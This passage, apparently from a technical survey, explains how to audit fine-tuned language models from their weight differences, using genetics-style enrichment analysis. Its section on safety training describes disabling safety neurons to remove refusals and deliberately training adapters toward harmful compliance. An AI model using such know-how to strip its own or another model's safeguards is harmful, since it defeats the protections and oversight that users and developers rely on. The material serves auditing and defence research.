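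Keeping the largest changes usually worked worse than keeping random ones, and rescaling the changes that were kept made the results worse still. With 70% deleted, the 7-billion-parameter maths model fell from 46.70% to 0.37% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Rescaling the largest changes is like estimating a country's total income by scaling up the incomes of the richest 30% instead of a random sample, which would give too high a figure.

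### The size of the error

Call the first-order effects a₁, a₂ and so on, with aᵢ = gᵢΔᵢ. After deletion and rescaling, each effect is 0 with probability p and aᵢ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p. Its average is still aᵢ, and its variance is

aᵢ²/(1 − p) − aᵢ² = aᵢ² · p/(1 − p)

The program deletes each entry independently, so the variances add. Taking the square root and dividing by the total effect gives

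relative error = √(p/(1 − p)) × √(Σaᵢ²) / |Σaᵢ|

With p = 0.99, the first factor is √99, or about 9.95. For one million equal effects with the same sign, √(Σaᵢ²) is 1,000 times the size of one effect and |Σaᵢ| is a million times, so their ratio is 0.001. Deleting 99% of the changes therefore gives a relative error of 9.95 × 0.001, or about 1%.

Now suppose that the number and size of the effects stay the same, but 52% of them raise the score and 48% lower it, about the same imbalance that Yang and colleagues found among the neurons of Gemma and Mistral. The net effect is only 40,000 times one effect, and the error rises to 25%. If the split is 50.5% to 49.5%, still with the same number and size of effects, the error is about 100%, so the edited model might have twice the original effect or none.

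Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, proved a closely related bound for the input to a single neuron. The small terms in this case are weight changes multiplied by incoming activations. For p above one half, the bound has the same two factors, √(p/(1 − p)) and the square root of the sum of the squared terms.

The derivation also assumes that the choice of which changes to delete does not depend on their effects. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, deliberately broke this assumption. They multiplied some of Llama 3 8B's weight changes by a constant k and rescaled the rest to compensate. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed at about 76% when they chose the changes at random, and at 74% to 76% when they chose all the negative changes. But when they chose by the sign of the product of each change and the gradient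 of the loss, accuracy fell to 27% at k = 0.9 and to almost zero at the other five values of k.

Shrinking a group of weight changes by only a tenth can ruin the model if the group is chosen by effect. This resembles population stratification in height scores, where tiny errors in the same direction added up to a large one. Tang and colleagues take the result as support for their first-order account, but that account fails when k is above 1. Their edit then strengthens the changes that lower the loss and weakens the ones that raise it, so the first-order sum predicts a lower loss, and presumably better answers if the gradient came from the same kind of problems. Accuracy still collapsed at k = 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, probably because the many small edits added up to one large step in a steep direction, where curvature matters more than slope.

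### Keeping only the signs

*BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) kept every change but discarded nearly all information about its size. For each weight matrix, it stored only whether each weight had gone up or down, plus one number, the average absolute change. Every weight in the matrix then moves by the same amount in its original direction. If the changes follow a bell curve, the rounding error, as a vector, is about 60% as long as the weight difference. The errors still mostly cancel when their effects are summed across weights, provided that the error in each weight is unrelated to that weight's gradient.

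In a second stage, they tuned the single number for each matrix so that the rounded model's outputs matched those of the original fine-tuned model on 800 short passages of web text. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B and its chat version. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

| Model | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 38.96 | 13.57 |
| Chat | 45.32 | 22.74 |
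| Chat, signs and average sizes | 41.10 | 18.27 |
| Chat, signs and tuned sizes | 44.95 | 20.24 |
| Chat, rank-128 approximation | 43.90 | 17.82 |
| Chat, rank-16 approximation | 42.57 | 7.13 |

Liu and colleagues call the loss in performance minimal, which is fair if the aim is to save memory, but an auditor cares more about how much of fine-tuning's effect survives. Signs and average sizes preserved only 34% of the gain on TruthfulQA and 51% of the gain on GSM8K. Tuning the single size used for each matrix raised these shares to 94% and 73%. In Llama 2 70B, the untuned version scored 41.63 on TruthfulQA, below the base model's 44.82, while the original chat model scored 52.77. This one number per matrix evidently matters a lot, because an error in it changes every effect in the matrix by the same proportion and so cannot average out.

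The exact size of each change seems to matter much less. Tang and colleagues replaced the common size with random sizes that had the same average, and performance stayed about the same. They also sorted the changes by size into 16 groups and replaced each change with its group's average, which takes four bits per weight. The resulting models matched or slightly beat the original fine-tunes.

The low-rank results show that this weight difference isn't simply a low-rank change. If chat training had mostly moved each matrix along a few directions, an approximation that keeps only a few directions should have worked well. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-128 approximation at 16 bits per number takes exactly as much storage as one bit per weight. It did better than the untuned signs on TruthfulQA but slightly worse on GSM8K, and clearly worse than the tuned signs on both. The rank-16 version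 was worse at maths than the base model. Some of the difference's many directions may still be noise with no effect on behaviour.

### Where deletion fails

Deng and colleagues tested DARE at higher deletion rates on four maths models. The last column shows the results with a smaller rescaling factor, which they chose using some labelled examples.

| Model | GSM8K, nothing deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted | 99% deleted, smaller factor |
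|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abel 7B | 58.3 | 37.3 | 0.0 | 20.2 |
| MetaMath 7B | 65.5 | 58.2 | 0.0 | 34.9 |
| WizardMath 7B | 54.9 | 47.1 | 0.0 | 35.6 |
| MetaMath Qwen2 0.5B | 42.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.2 |

The smaller factor works for the same reason that geneticists shrink noisy effect estimates. Dividing the surviving changes by 1 − p gives the right total on average, but an auditor or engineer deletes only once, and the total from one random deletion can be far off. If the relative error is e, multiplying the rescaled changes by 1/(1 + e²) minimises the expected squared error, which means halving them when the error is 100%.

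The additive formula explains only part of the collapse. Going from 95% to 99% deletion multiplies the error by about 2.3, which seems too small an increase to explain MetaMath 7B's drop from 58.2 to zero. Solving a maths problem takes many steps, and one wrong step can make the answer wrong, so accuracy may fall much faster than the underlying error grows.

The relative error in the formula also doesn't depend on the overall size of the weight difference. If every change were ten times as large, the numerator and the denominator would both grow tenfold. In practice, though, size matters a lot. Yu and colleagues took a coding model built from Llama 2 in two stages and measured its weight difference from Llama 2 instead of from the intermediate model. Typical changes were then above 0.01 instead of below 0.0002. Deleting 10% of these changes cut the model's score on a programming test from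 63.4 to zero.

One reason is curvature. Deletion and rescaling leave the average of each change alone but increase its average square, which adds

½ · p/(1 − p) · Σ HᵢᵢΔᵢ²

to the expected score. Making every change ten times as large multiplies this term by 100 and the first-order effects by only ten. A second reason is damage to abilities that fine-tuning never changed. Their net effect is near zero, so cancellation had protected them, and the noise from deletion grows with the size of the changes.

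The weight differences of recent models are harder to compress because these models have had more fine-tuning. As Li and colleagues increased the number of maths examples from 100,000 to 14 million, the average weight change in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.00049 to 0.0021. They then tested heavily trained models, including several from the Qwen3 family. Randomly deleting seven eighths of the weight difference removed 86% of fine-tuning's gains on average. On a maths competition, one model scored 3.2 after deletion, below its base model's 7.8. Keeping only the signs of the weight differences removed 56% of the gains, but the reported scores are identical to those for plain one-bit rounding, which suggests that Li and colleagues skipped the tuning stage. Adding a low-rank correction to the signs reduced the loss to 6%.

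That combination suggests that these updates have a mixed architecture, with a few strong shared directions and a great many small changes. Other evidence supports this. Deng and colleagues studied a maths model whose weights had moved by 0.017 on average. They found that randomly deleting 30% of the changes reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 64.5% to zero, while deleting the smallest 30% reduced it only to 61%.

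### Counting the effects

It is tempting to conclude from DARE that a behaviour depends on thousands or millions of separate weight changes. The formula does allow a limited conclusion of this kind. Define the effective number of effects as

Mₑ = (Σaᵢ)² / Σaᵢ²

The relative error is then √(p/((1 − p)·Mₑ)). If deleting 99% of the changes typically alters the effect by no more than 10%, Mₑ must be at least 9,900. The number of nonzero effects is at least Mₑ, so at least 9,900 weight changes contribute. The number of nonzero effects can also be much larger than Mₑ. For example, the million effects with a 50.5% to 49.5% split have an Mₑ of only 100.

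The bound counts weights, and a single change can involve many weights. If the weight differences from a rank-1 LoRA adapter mostly have effects of the same sign, Mₑ could be in the millions even though the adapter moves the matrix along a single direction. The same problem would arise in genetics with a long stretch of DNA that people always inherit whole, since every SNP in it would seem to contribute.

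Redundancy can also hide errors in the sum. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal signal exceeds 1, and fine-tuning raises the signal to 3. Random deletion could halve the signal without changing any refusals, so the error in the sum might be 50% while the measured error is zero. The bound of 9,900 would then be far too high. A continuous score, such as the log-probability of a refusal, avoids most of this problem.

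Training choices also affect tolerance to deletion. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on a grammar task with and without a penalty for moving away from the base weights. Deleting 99% of the weight difference cut the score from 56.2 to 4.3 without the penalty, but only from 59.3 to 57.2 with it. Both versions had learned the task about equally well, so their tolerance reflects how training stored the skill more than how complicated the skill is. Most of these results come from supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may change far fewer weights.

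An auditor could still learn from deletion by repeating it with different random choices and measuring how much a continuous score varies. With p = 0.5, the first factor in the error formula is 1, so the standard deviation across repeats estimates √(Σaᵢ²). If fine-tuning raised the score by 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.003, Mₑ is about 10,000. Restricting deletion to one layer would estimate that layer's share of Σaᵢ², much as geneticists divide heritability among categories of DNA. This method is only a proposal so far, and an auditor would first need to check that the effects are close to additive. A simple check is to split the weight difference into two random halves, add each half to the base model without rescaling, and see whether the two changes in the score sum to the change from adding the whole difference.

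## Reinforcement learning and safety training: which parameters change

Enrichment analysis is only informative if a behaviour's effect is concentrated in some part of the model. If every layer contributes in proportion to its size, all the enrichment ratios are about 1. Reinforcement learning and safety training both look promising, though they are harder to interpret than they first appear. Reinforcement learning seems to leave most weights exactly as they were, and several research groups have traced refusals to small sets of neurons.

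### Sparse updates with nearly full rank

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten language models before and after reinforcement learning with seven algorithms. They count DPO as reinforcement learning, although it learns from fixed pairs of answers. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters stayed the same. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through about 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning with no supervised fine-tuning first, 86% stayed the same. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of parameters unchanged.

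The changes were spread across the layers, with a similar share in nearly every weight matrix except the small normalisation layers, which barely changed. On average, the updates had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, unlike the low-rank updates of a LoRA adapter.

Near-full rank is weak evidence that an update's effect is spread across many directions, because rank counts every independent direction in a matrix, however tiny. An update that makes random changes to 5% of a large matrix's entries almost always has full rank, and rounding can give a low-rank update full rank too. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that the single strongest direction in each matrix's update accounts for most of the improvement in reasoning but makes up only a small part of the update's squared size.

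Mukherjee and colleagues also followed one model through training with PRIME, an algorithm that rewards intermediate reasoning steps as well as final answers. About 20% of its parameters changed consistently, 8% received updates that cancelled out, and the remaining 70% or so seemed untouched. The researchers then retrained the starting model, updating only the parameters that had changed by the end of a full run. This model scored 72.2 on a maths test, compared with 69.8 for the fully trained model, and 90.5% of the two models' weights matched to within 0.00001.

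The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because frozen weights match automatically if full training would have left them unchanged. In the released PRIME model, 77% of the weights had not changed. If the same was true in this experiment, the other 23% contributed only 13.5 percentage points to the match.

Mukherjee and colleagues point to the training data to explain how many parameters change. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of parameters unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Penalties for drifting from the original model made almost no difference. But some of these comparisons used public models, so the learning rate may have varied along with the data.

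### Updates lost to rounding

All the models in that study store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format precise to only two or three decimal digits. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) report in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that an update generally disappears if it is smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. They used a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning and moves a weight by about that much per step. A weight of 0.02 would need about 26 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed.

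Training programs usually keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small updates can accumulate, and round it to 16 bits to run the model. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured, for different number formats, how many weights changed in an average training step of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Number format | Weights that changed in one step |
|---|---|
| 8-bit (FP8) | 0.07% |
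| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 0.61% |
| 16-bit with finer precision (FP16) | 2.43% |
| 32-bit (FP32) | 99.46% |

The training is the same in every row, so the sparsity comes from the rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of parameters had a nonzero gradient at each step, which suggests that most of PRIME's "untouched" parameters received updates too small to change their stored values. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in 32-bit precision and found identical performance without the sparsity.

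So the sparsity is largely the result of a detection threshold. A SNP that misses the significance threshold in a GWAS still affects height, but an update lost in rounding has no effect on the model that people run. If an auditor downloads a bfloat16 model and its base, the weights that differ between the two files account for the entire change in behaviour, whatever the lab's 32-bit copy contains.

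The share of parameters counted as unchanged can depend on the cutoff researchers choose. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences below 0.00001, though some of these are real changes in the stored file. When they lowered the cutoff to almost zero, the share fell from 96% to 72% in their sparsest model and from 81% to 52% in a model trained with the PPO algorithm. It hardly changed in some other models.

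Different definitions of a changed parameter give very different counts. *PRISM* (2026) counts parameters that moved by more than 1%, and their share grew from 1.5% after 20 training steps to 5% or 6% after 960. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counts parameters that moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in their matrix, and found none after reinforcement learning in either of the two models tested.

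### Where the changes are, and where the effect is

Rounding may not explain everything. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a count designed for bfloat16 and still found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. The paper also compared five models trained from the same parent with different data and algorithms. Of the positions in one layer that changed in either model of a pair, 55% to 60% changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

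Zhu and colleagues attribute the overlap to the structure of the pretrained model, which steers updates towards some positions. To test this, they rotated or rearranged some of a model's matrices in ways that left its outputs unchanged. After retraining, the overlap in those layers fell to chance. But small weights need smaller updates to change after rounding, and the rotation also changes which weights are small. Rounding could therefore explain part of the overlap and part of its drop. Raising the learning rate removed most of the apparent sparsity, as expected if many updates had been slightly too small to survive rounding.

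A layer's importance may depend little on how many of its weights changed. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares two versions of a 64-layer coding model, trained by reinforcement learning towards different goals. The squared weight difference was spread almost evenly over layers 2 to 63. But in hybrids with some layers from each version, layers 24 to 31 accounted for about half the difference in behaviour, while the first and last quarters of the network had almost no effect. Those eight layers are an eighth of the total, so their enrichment is about 4, which an auditor who measured only the size of the changes would have missed.

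Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, looked for concentration at the level of single parameters. Before any training, they measured how sensitive a model's answers were to each parameter, using the average squared slope of the answers' log-probability. The most sensitive 1% of parameters contained 47% of the largest 1% of gradients, a 47-fold enrichment over chance. Training only the most sensitive 0.1% gave 85% of the improvement from full training, while training random sets of the same size did much worse.

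Choosing these parameters before training avoids the circularity of picking whatever changed most, but some of the 47-fold enrichment could be noise. The gradient estimate averages each answer's slope multiplied by its reward. Even if the rewards were random, the estimate would vary most for parameters with large slopes, so the largest estimates would still tend to fall on the most sensitive parameters. Shuffling the rewards among the answers would show how much enrichment arises by chance. The training result doesn't have this problem, but it shows only that a small set of parameters can be enough. Full training may spread its effect much more widely.

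*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on full training. Shiromani calculated how strongly a weight difference changes a model's next-word predictions, per unit of squared length, and compared this with a random change of the same length. The effect was about 5 times that of a random change for supervised fine-tuning, 400 to 1,500 times for reinforcement learning, and 400 to 23,000 times for DPO.

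Shiromani then kept the size and position of every weight change but chose its sign at random. For DPO, this cut the effect by a factor of about 500 to 10,000. Larger changes also tended to fall on more sensitive weights within a matrix, but this raised the effect by a factor of only 1.1 to 2 for reinforcement learning and up to about 5 for some DPO models. Most of the effect therefore comes from many changes pushing in the same direction, and little from a few changes landing on especially sensitive weights.

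The sign experiment also gives an estimate of Mₑ, the effective number of effects, because Mₑ equals the squared total effect divided by the average squared total effect when the signs are random. Averaged over many outputs, Mₑ is about 500 to 10,000 for DPO but only about 3 for supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning moved the weights more than a hundred times as far as DPO did, and most of that movement probably cancels out, so the low figure doesn't mean that only three weights contribute.

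### Does safety have its own place in the network?

Several groups have found that refusals in aligned models depend on a few thousand neurons, or on a single direction in the activations, and that disabling these removes many refusals without much harm to other abilities. Chen and colleagues' safety neurons, which recovered most of the safety gain from DPO, also suggest that safety behaviour depends on a small part of the model.

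Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, reached a different conclusion in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and ranked the directions of the difference by how much of the change each contained. If the top directions were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should act mainly through them, and training on maths problems should not.

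Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers. In both cases, about as much of the update lay along the top directions as along the same number of random directions. Changes along the top directions affected behaviour more for their size, but they increased maths accuracy as well as harmfulness. The researchers concluded that these directions matter for learning in general.

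In a second test, a fifth of the training examples were harmful and the rest were maths problems. The table shows the results of keeping only half the directions of the update. Each cell gives accuracy on school maths problems, then a harm score from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Model | Before | Random half | Top alignment half | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.47, 1.55 | 0.52, 1.68 | 0.55, 1.80 | 0.60, 2.16 |
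| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.61, 1.47 | 0.64, 1.57 | 0.65, 1.69 | 0.73, 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74, 1.30 | 0.75, 1.48 | 0.75, 1.60 | 0.81, 1.96 |

No choice of directions gives the maths gain without the harm. However, the alignment half raised the harm score 1.7 to 2.2 times as much as the random half did, but raised maths accuracy only 1.0 to 1.6 times as much. The alignment half may be weakly enriched for harm, though a difference of 0.01 in accuracy is within the noise, and the smallest model shows the opposite pattern when only a quarter of the directions remain.

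Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different updates. Harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with maths fine-tuning. If safety had its own directions, harmful fine-tuning should have overlapped most with alignment, because the two affect safety in opposite ways. In models the researchers trained only for safety, the safety update overlapped more with the maths update than with the harmful one. The result for activations was similar. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts were not consistently more similar to each other than to those from harmless maths prompts.

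These findings don't necessarily contradict the work on safety neurons. Disabling a neuron can show that refusals depend on it, but not that safety training changed it or that it has no other use. Similarly, rare mutations can point to important genes that contribute little to heritability. Ponkshe and colleagues also tested only linear directions, mostly the strongest ones in each update. If safety depended on 1,000 of 500,000 neurons, those neurons might barely influence the strongest directions.

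Training may also affect how concentrated safety is in a network. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tried to spread it more widely. During fine-tuning, they gradually disabled the neurons most important for safety, so that the rest of the model had to learn to refuse harmful requests. In four models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, refusals became much harder to remove by disabling neurons, even when three times as many were disabled as before. The models also resisted many prompt-only attacks and largely kept their general abilities.

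This suggests that safety is not inherently concentrated, and that an enrichment result for one model may not apply to another with the same behaviour. Alternatively, safety in the new models may still be fairly concentrated, but in neurons that existing search methods find less easily. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested two such methods and an attack on a single activation direction, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

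### An enrichment ratio for weights

To apply enrichment to a weight difference, an auditor could use first-order effects. If aᵢ is parameter i's change multiplied by its gradient, the enrichment of a component C is

enrichment = (sum of aᵢ in C / sum of all aᵢ) / (parameters in C / all parameters)

Suppose a model has a billion parameters, and fine-tuning raises the log-probability of a refusal by 2.0. A group of layers with 100 million parameters contributes 0.6 of this. The group has 10% of the parameters and accounts for 30% of the effect, so its enrichment is 3. The remaining parameters have an enrichment of 70%/90%, or about 0.78, so a parameter in the group contributes on average almost four times as much as one outside it.

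Nobody seems to have published this ratio for safety training with a suitable comparison, and it would be harder to interpret than the equivalent ratio in genetics.

Heritability is a share of variance, so a category's true contribution can't be negative, but a component's first-order effect can be. If one component contributes +5.0, another −3.6 and the rest +0.6, the total is 2.0, but the first component's share is 250% and the second's is −180%. When the total is close to zero, these shares become meaningless. Squaring each effect before adding avoids negative shares, but it discards the signs, which Shiromani found to matter most. A million small effects would get the same score whether they added up or cancelled out. An auditor should probably report both the signed and squared shares, along with the plain sum for each component.

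Changes to neighbouring weights are also correlated, so a component with 100 million parameters may contain only a few independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the group in the example has ten equal blocks, and one contributes 21% of the model's total effect while the others contribute 1% each. Without that block, the group has 9.1% of the remaining parameters and 11.4% of the remaining effect, so its enrichment falls from 3 to 1.25. Leaving out one block at a time, as Finucane and colleagues did with the genome, would show how much the enrichment depends on a single block.

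The choice of categories is also partly arbitrary. Zhu and colleagues' rotations change the numbers in a network's matrices without changing its outputs. If an auditor rotates the base and fine-tuned models in the same way, the first-order effects of individual entries change, but their sum over a whole matrix doesn't. Enrichment is therefore safer to calculate for whole matrices, layers or attention heads than for scattered sets of weights, although the sum of squared effects can change even for a whole matrix.

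### What counts as unusual

An auditor can conclude little from an enrichment of 3 without knowing what ratio an ordinary fine-tune produces. The easiest baseline, shuffling the weight changes among positions and recalculating the ratio many times, destroys the coordination between changes that any successful training produces. Shiromani's results suggest that almost every fine-tuned model would look extraordinary next to a shuffled version of itself. Shuffling also does not account for the positions that different training runs share because they started from the same base model.

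Reference fine-tunes keep both features. Suppose the shuffled versions have an average enrichment of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.02, while 20 reference fine-tunes average 2.7 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The audited model's enrichment of 3 is 100 standard deviations above the shuffled average, but only one above the reference average. The layers have a large effect on refusals, but it is within the usual range for the reference fine-tunes.

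Some reference models may hardly change refusals at all, which would make their ratios unstable. The auditor could instead compare the component's summed effect, in log-probability, across all the models. Twenty references also can't support a very strong claim, because an audited model that is no different from them would still have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of having the highest value. Testing many components makes a false alarm more likely.

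The references also need to be trained with the right recipe. When Shiromani repeated a published DPO recipe from the same starting model, the length of the weight difference came within 1% of the original, and its effect relative to a random change came within 4%. A simpler DPO recipe from the same starting model gave an effect five to six times smaller. The loss function and batch size together accounted for most of that gap, and the preference data contributed about a factor of two. Training entirely in bfloat16, without a 32-bit copy of the weights, reduced the effect by up to a factor of seven and created a false association between how much a weight changed and how sensitive it was. An auditor who doesn't know the developer's settings could easily mistake the effect of an unusual batch size for evidence of unusual behaviour.

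## Collections of fine-tuned models: predicting behaviour from weights

Twenty reference fine-tunes can show whether one model is unusual, but they are far too few for an association study. Researchers have built several collections of thousands of fine-tuned models that share a base model, and have trained programs to predict a model's properties from its weights alone. The predictions are often very accurate, but some of these programs may mostly be detecting how the model was trained rather than how it behaves.

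### 65,000 models of faces

The closest work to a GWAS on models was done on image generators, not language models. In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) used a version of Stable Diffusion, which generates an image by gradually removing noise, guided by a text prompt. They fine-tuned it about 65,000 times, each time on ten synthetic images of one face. Each resulting model could draw its own person in new settings. They used rank-1 LoRA adapters, so each model had only about 100,000 trained weights.

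Each face came from a photograph in CelebA, a set of celebrity photos with yes-or-no labels such as "male" and "bald". To connect the labels to the weights, Dravid and colleagues first ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the models differ most. They kept the first 1,000 directions, so that 1,000 coordinates z described each model. For each label they then used least squares to fit

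label ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + b₁₀₀₀z₁₀₀₀

and converted the coefficients b back into a direction in the original space of 100,000 numbers.

The fitted sum has the same form as a polygenic score, with components in place of SNPs. The method fits all the components together, whereas a GWAS tests SNPs one at a time. The method also takes its "trait" from a label on the training photograph, not from a measurement of what the model draws.

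To test whether the directions affected the images, the researchers added a multiple of a direction to a model's weights and generated new ones. They did this for 100 people they had left out of the fitting. Many people appear in several photographs, so this meant leaving out about 1,000 models.

The weight edits were compared with asking for the change in the prompt and with Concept Sliders, an existing method that trains a separate adapter for each attribute. A face-recognition network scored how well each edit preserved the person's identity, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The weight edits scored 0.45 for changing gender, against 0.39 for the better alternative, 0.45 against 0.33 for making the person chubby, and 0.72 against 0.53 for narrowing the eyes. In a separate study, 25 people preferred the weight edits to Concept Sliders 72% of the time and to prompting 87% of the time.

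Geneticists can't run this kind of test on people. If adding the "beard" direction to a model's weights produces a beard, the direction as a whole has an effect, but the test doesn't show which of the 100,000 numbers caused it.

With only 100 components, the direction for "goatee" relied partly on skin colour, and with 10,000 it could also change the eyes or clothes. The leading components mix many attributes. The first, for example, changes age, hair colour and hairstyle together. This is similar to how the leading components of human DNA follow ancestry.

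Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that when attributes occur together, such as being male and having facial hair, the direction for one can also include the other. This overlap shrank as they added models. Adding more should keep reducing it as long as the collection includes men without facial hair, but no number of models can separate two attributes that always occur together.

### Relatives in the collection

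The 65,000 models are not fully independent, because many represent the same person. Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapters as Data*, reused the collection and counted only 9,256 distinct people in it, with a median of six adapters each. They randomly split a sample of 8,192 adapters into training and test sets, so the same person could appear in both. They acknowledge that this makes their test scores too optimistic. Geneticists removed relatives from the early heritability studies of height for a similar reason.

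They mainly wanted to compress the adapters with a neural network and edit the compressed versions, but they also edited the weights directly. They found directions for both kinds of edit with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Each compressed adapter had 79,872 coordinates, and there were only about 5,734 adapters to train on, so infinitely many directions fit the labels perfectly. Ridge regression picks one with small coefficients.

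The directions still worked for several traits. Only 2.5% of the adapters are labelled "bald", but the baldness direction made hair recede smoothly without changing the rest of the face. The directions for "male" and "eyeglasses" also gave clean edits, while the one for "oval face" did very little. Evidently, a direction can be useful even when the data don't determine its individual entries, so an auditor should be careful about treating the largest entries as the weights that cause the trait.

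The entries are hard to determine partly because weight changes are correlated, as neighbouring SNPs are. Grävinghoff and colleagues added independent random noise to every weight of an adapter, measured in standard deviations of the weights in the collection. At half a standard deviation, the faces were still broadly recognisable. At three quarters, most images turned into texture, and at one standard deviation no faces remained. Adding the same relative amount of noise to the compressed version did much less damage. This suggests that the weights in a working adapter have to change together.

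Geneticists can narrow a signal down to one region because correlation between SNPs mostly fades with distance. In an adapter, two weights can change together in every model even if they are in distant layers, and association alone then can't separate their effects.

### Reading a language model's adapter

The same LoRA weight change can be stored in many ways, because the model uses only the product BA and many pairs of matrices have the same product. For example, doubling B and halving A changes the stored numbers but not the model. A program that reads LoRA adapters has to handle this ambiguity, which doesn't arise with DNA.

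Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, avoid this by converting each product into a standard form before their program reads it. They compared the program with three that read the raw A and B matrices, testing how well each identified facial attributes from image adapters. They measured AUROC, the probability that a program gives a higher score to a random model with the attribute than to a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The raw-matrix programs had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.61, and their own program had 0.90.

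Han and colleagues also trained adapters for the language model Llama 3.2 3B. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) had earlier trained 2,000 adapters for Qwen2 1.5B in *Learning on LoRAs*. The table gives the best results from both studies.

| Adapters | Property predicted from the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 for Qwen2 | Accuracy on a science test | R² of 0.987 |
| 10,000 for Llama 3.2 | Accuracy on a science test | Correlation of 0.990 |
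| 2,000 for Qwen2 | Which question sources were in the training data | 62.5% correct |
| 20,000 for Llama 3.2 | Emotions in the training text | AUROC of 0.61 |

The programs predict a model's performance almost perfectly, but they are much less accurate at identifying its training data. They correctly judge whether a question source was missing from that data 62.5% of the time, a modest improvement on the roughly 53% achieved by always guessing that it was missing.

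The training recipe probably explains the near-perfect results. Putterman and colleagues chose the settings for each adapter at random, with learning rates that varied by a factor of 100. Han and colleagues trained all 10,000 adapters on the same questions, so differences in accuracy could come only from the settings and chance. A model trained at a tiny learning rate barely differs from its base, and a program can detect that without using any information about science.

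An experiment by Putterman and colleagues supports this. They gave a program only the singular values of each update, which measure how strongly the update acts along each of its main directions but not what the directions are. Reversing the sign of every weight change can ruin the model, but it leaves the singular values the same. The program still predicted test accuracy with an R² of 0.983, so in that collection the size of the update was nearly enough to predict accuracy.

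A model's weights can reveal what it was trained on as well as its training settings. Putterman and colleagues also fine-tuned 2,046 image models with identical settings, two for every possible selection from ten kinds of object. Their best program identified which kinds were in a model's training data 90% of the time, compared with 66% for a program using the singular values. The singular values were better for predicting the number of kinds. The size of an update therefore seems to reflect the amount of training material, and its direction the content.

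Language may be a harder case, or these tests may just have been difficult. Each adapter in the emotion collection was trained on a single text, so there may have been very little to find.

### Predicting harmful compliance

A safety auditor cares more about harmful behaviour than test accuracy. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) built 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B, most of them deliberately bad. Ten healthy ones learned to imitate good answers through supervised fine-tuning. Eight learned to prefer harmful answers over harmless ones through DPO, the preference training used in the toxicity studies. Six more learned to prefer unhelpful answers, also through DPO.

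Paul trained a classifier to tell healthy adapters from "drifted" ones, using the singular values of each update and how closely its main directions matched those of the average healthy adapter. The classifier made no mistakes on the test adapters. Across the 24 adapters, its drift score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the share of 330 harmful instructions that the model followed.

Paul points out that this correlation comes mostly from the gap between the two groups. The healthy adapters, all trained with supervised fine-tuning, had drift scores near 0.001, and the others, all trained with DPO, had scores near 0.999, with little in between. The classifier could therefore have learned to recognise DPO without learning anything about harm.

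The unhelpful adapters make this more plausible. The classifier gave them almost the maximum drift score, although they followed 15.3% of the harmful instructions, compared with 11.2% for the healthy adapters and 26.6% for the harmful ones.

Paul also tested the classifier on adapters made without training, by computing a direction from the model's activations and writing it directly into the LoRA matrices. The classifier rated all of these adapters healthier than every DPO adapter, even though they had damaged the model so badly that it produced incoherent text. Because of that damage, the result may not apply to working models made by other methods, but an auditor would still want the classifier to flag a broken model.

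The comparison between harmful and unhelpful adapters is fairer, because both kinds used DPO with the same settings. A classifier separated these perfectly too, but the test included only five adapters. All the DPO runs also used the same random seed and 200 training examples, and differed mainly in how long they trained. The adapters for each objective are therefore probably more like checkpoints from one training run than independently trained models. Perfect separation might mean only that the classifier can distinguish two training sets.

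### A polygenic score for training examples

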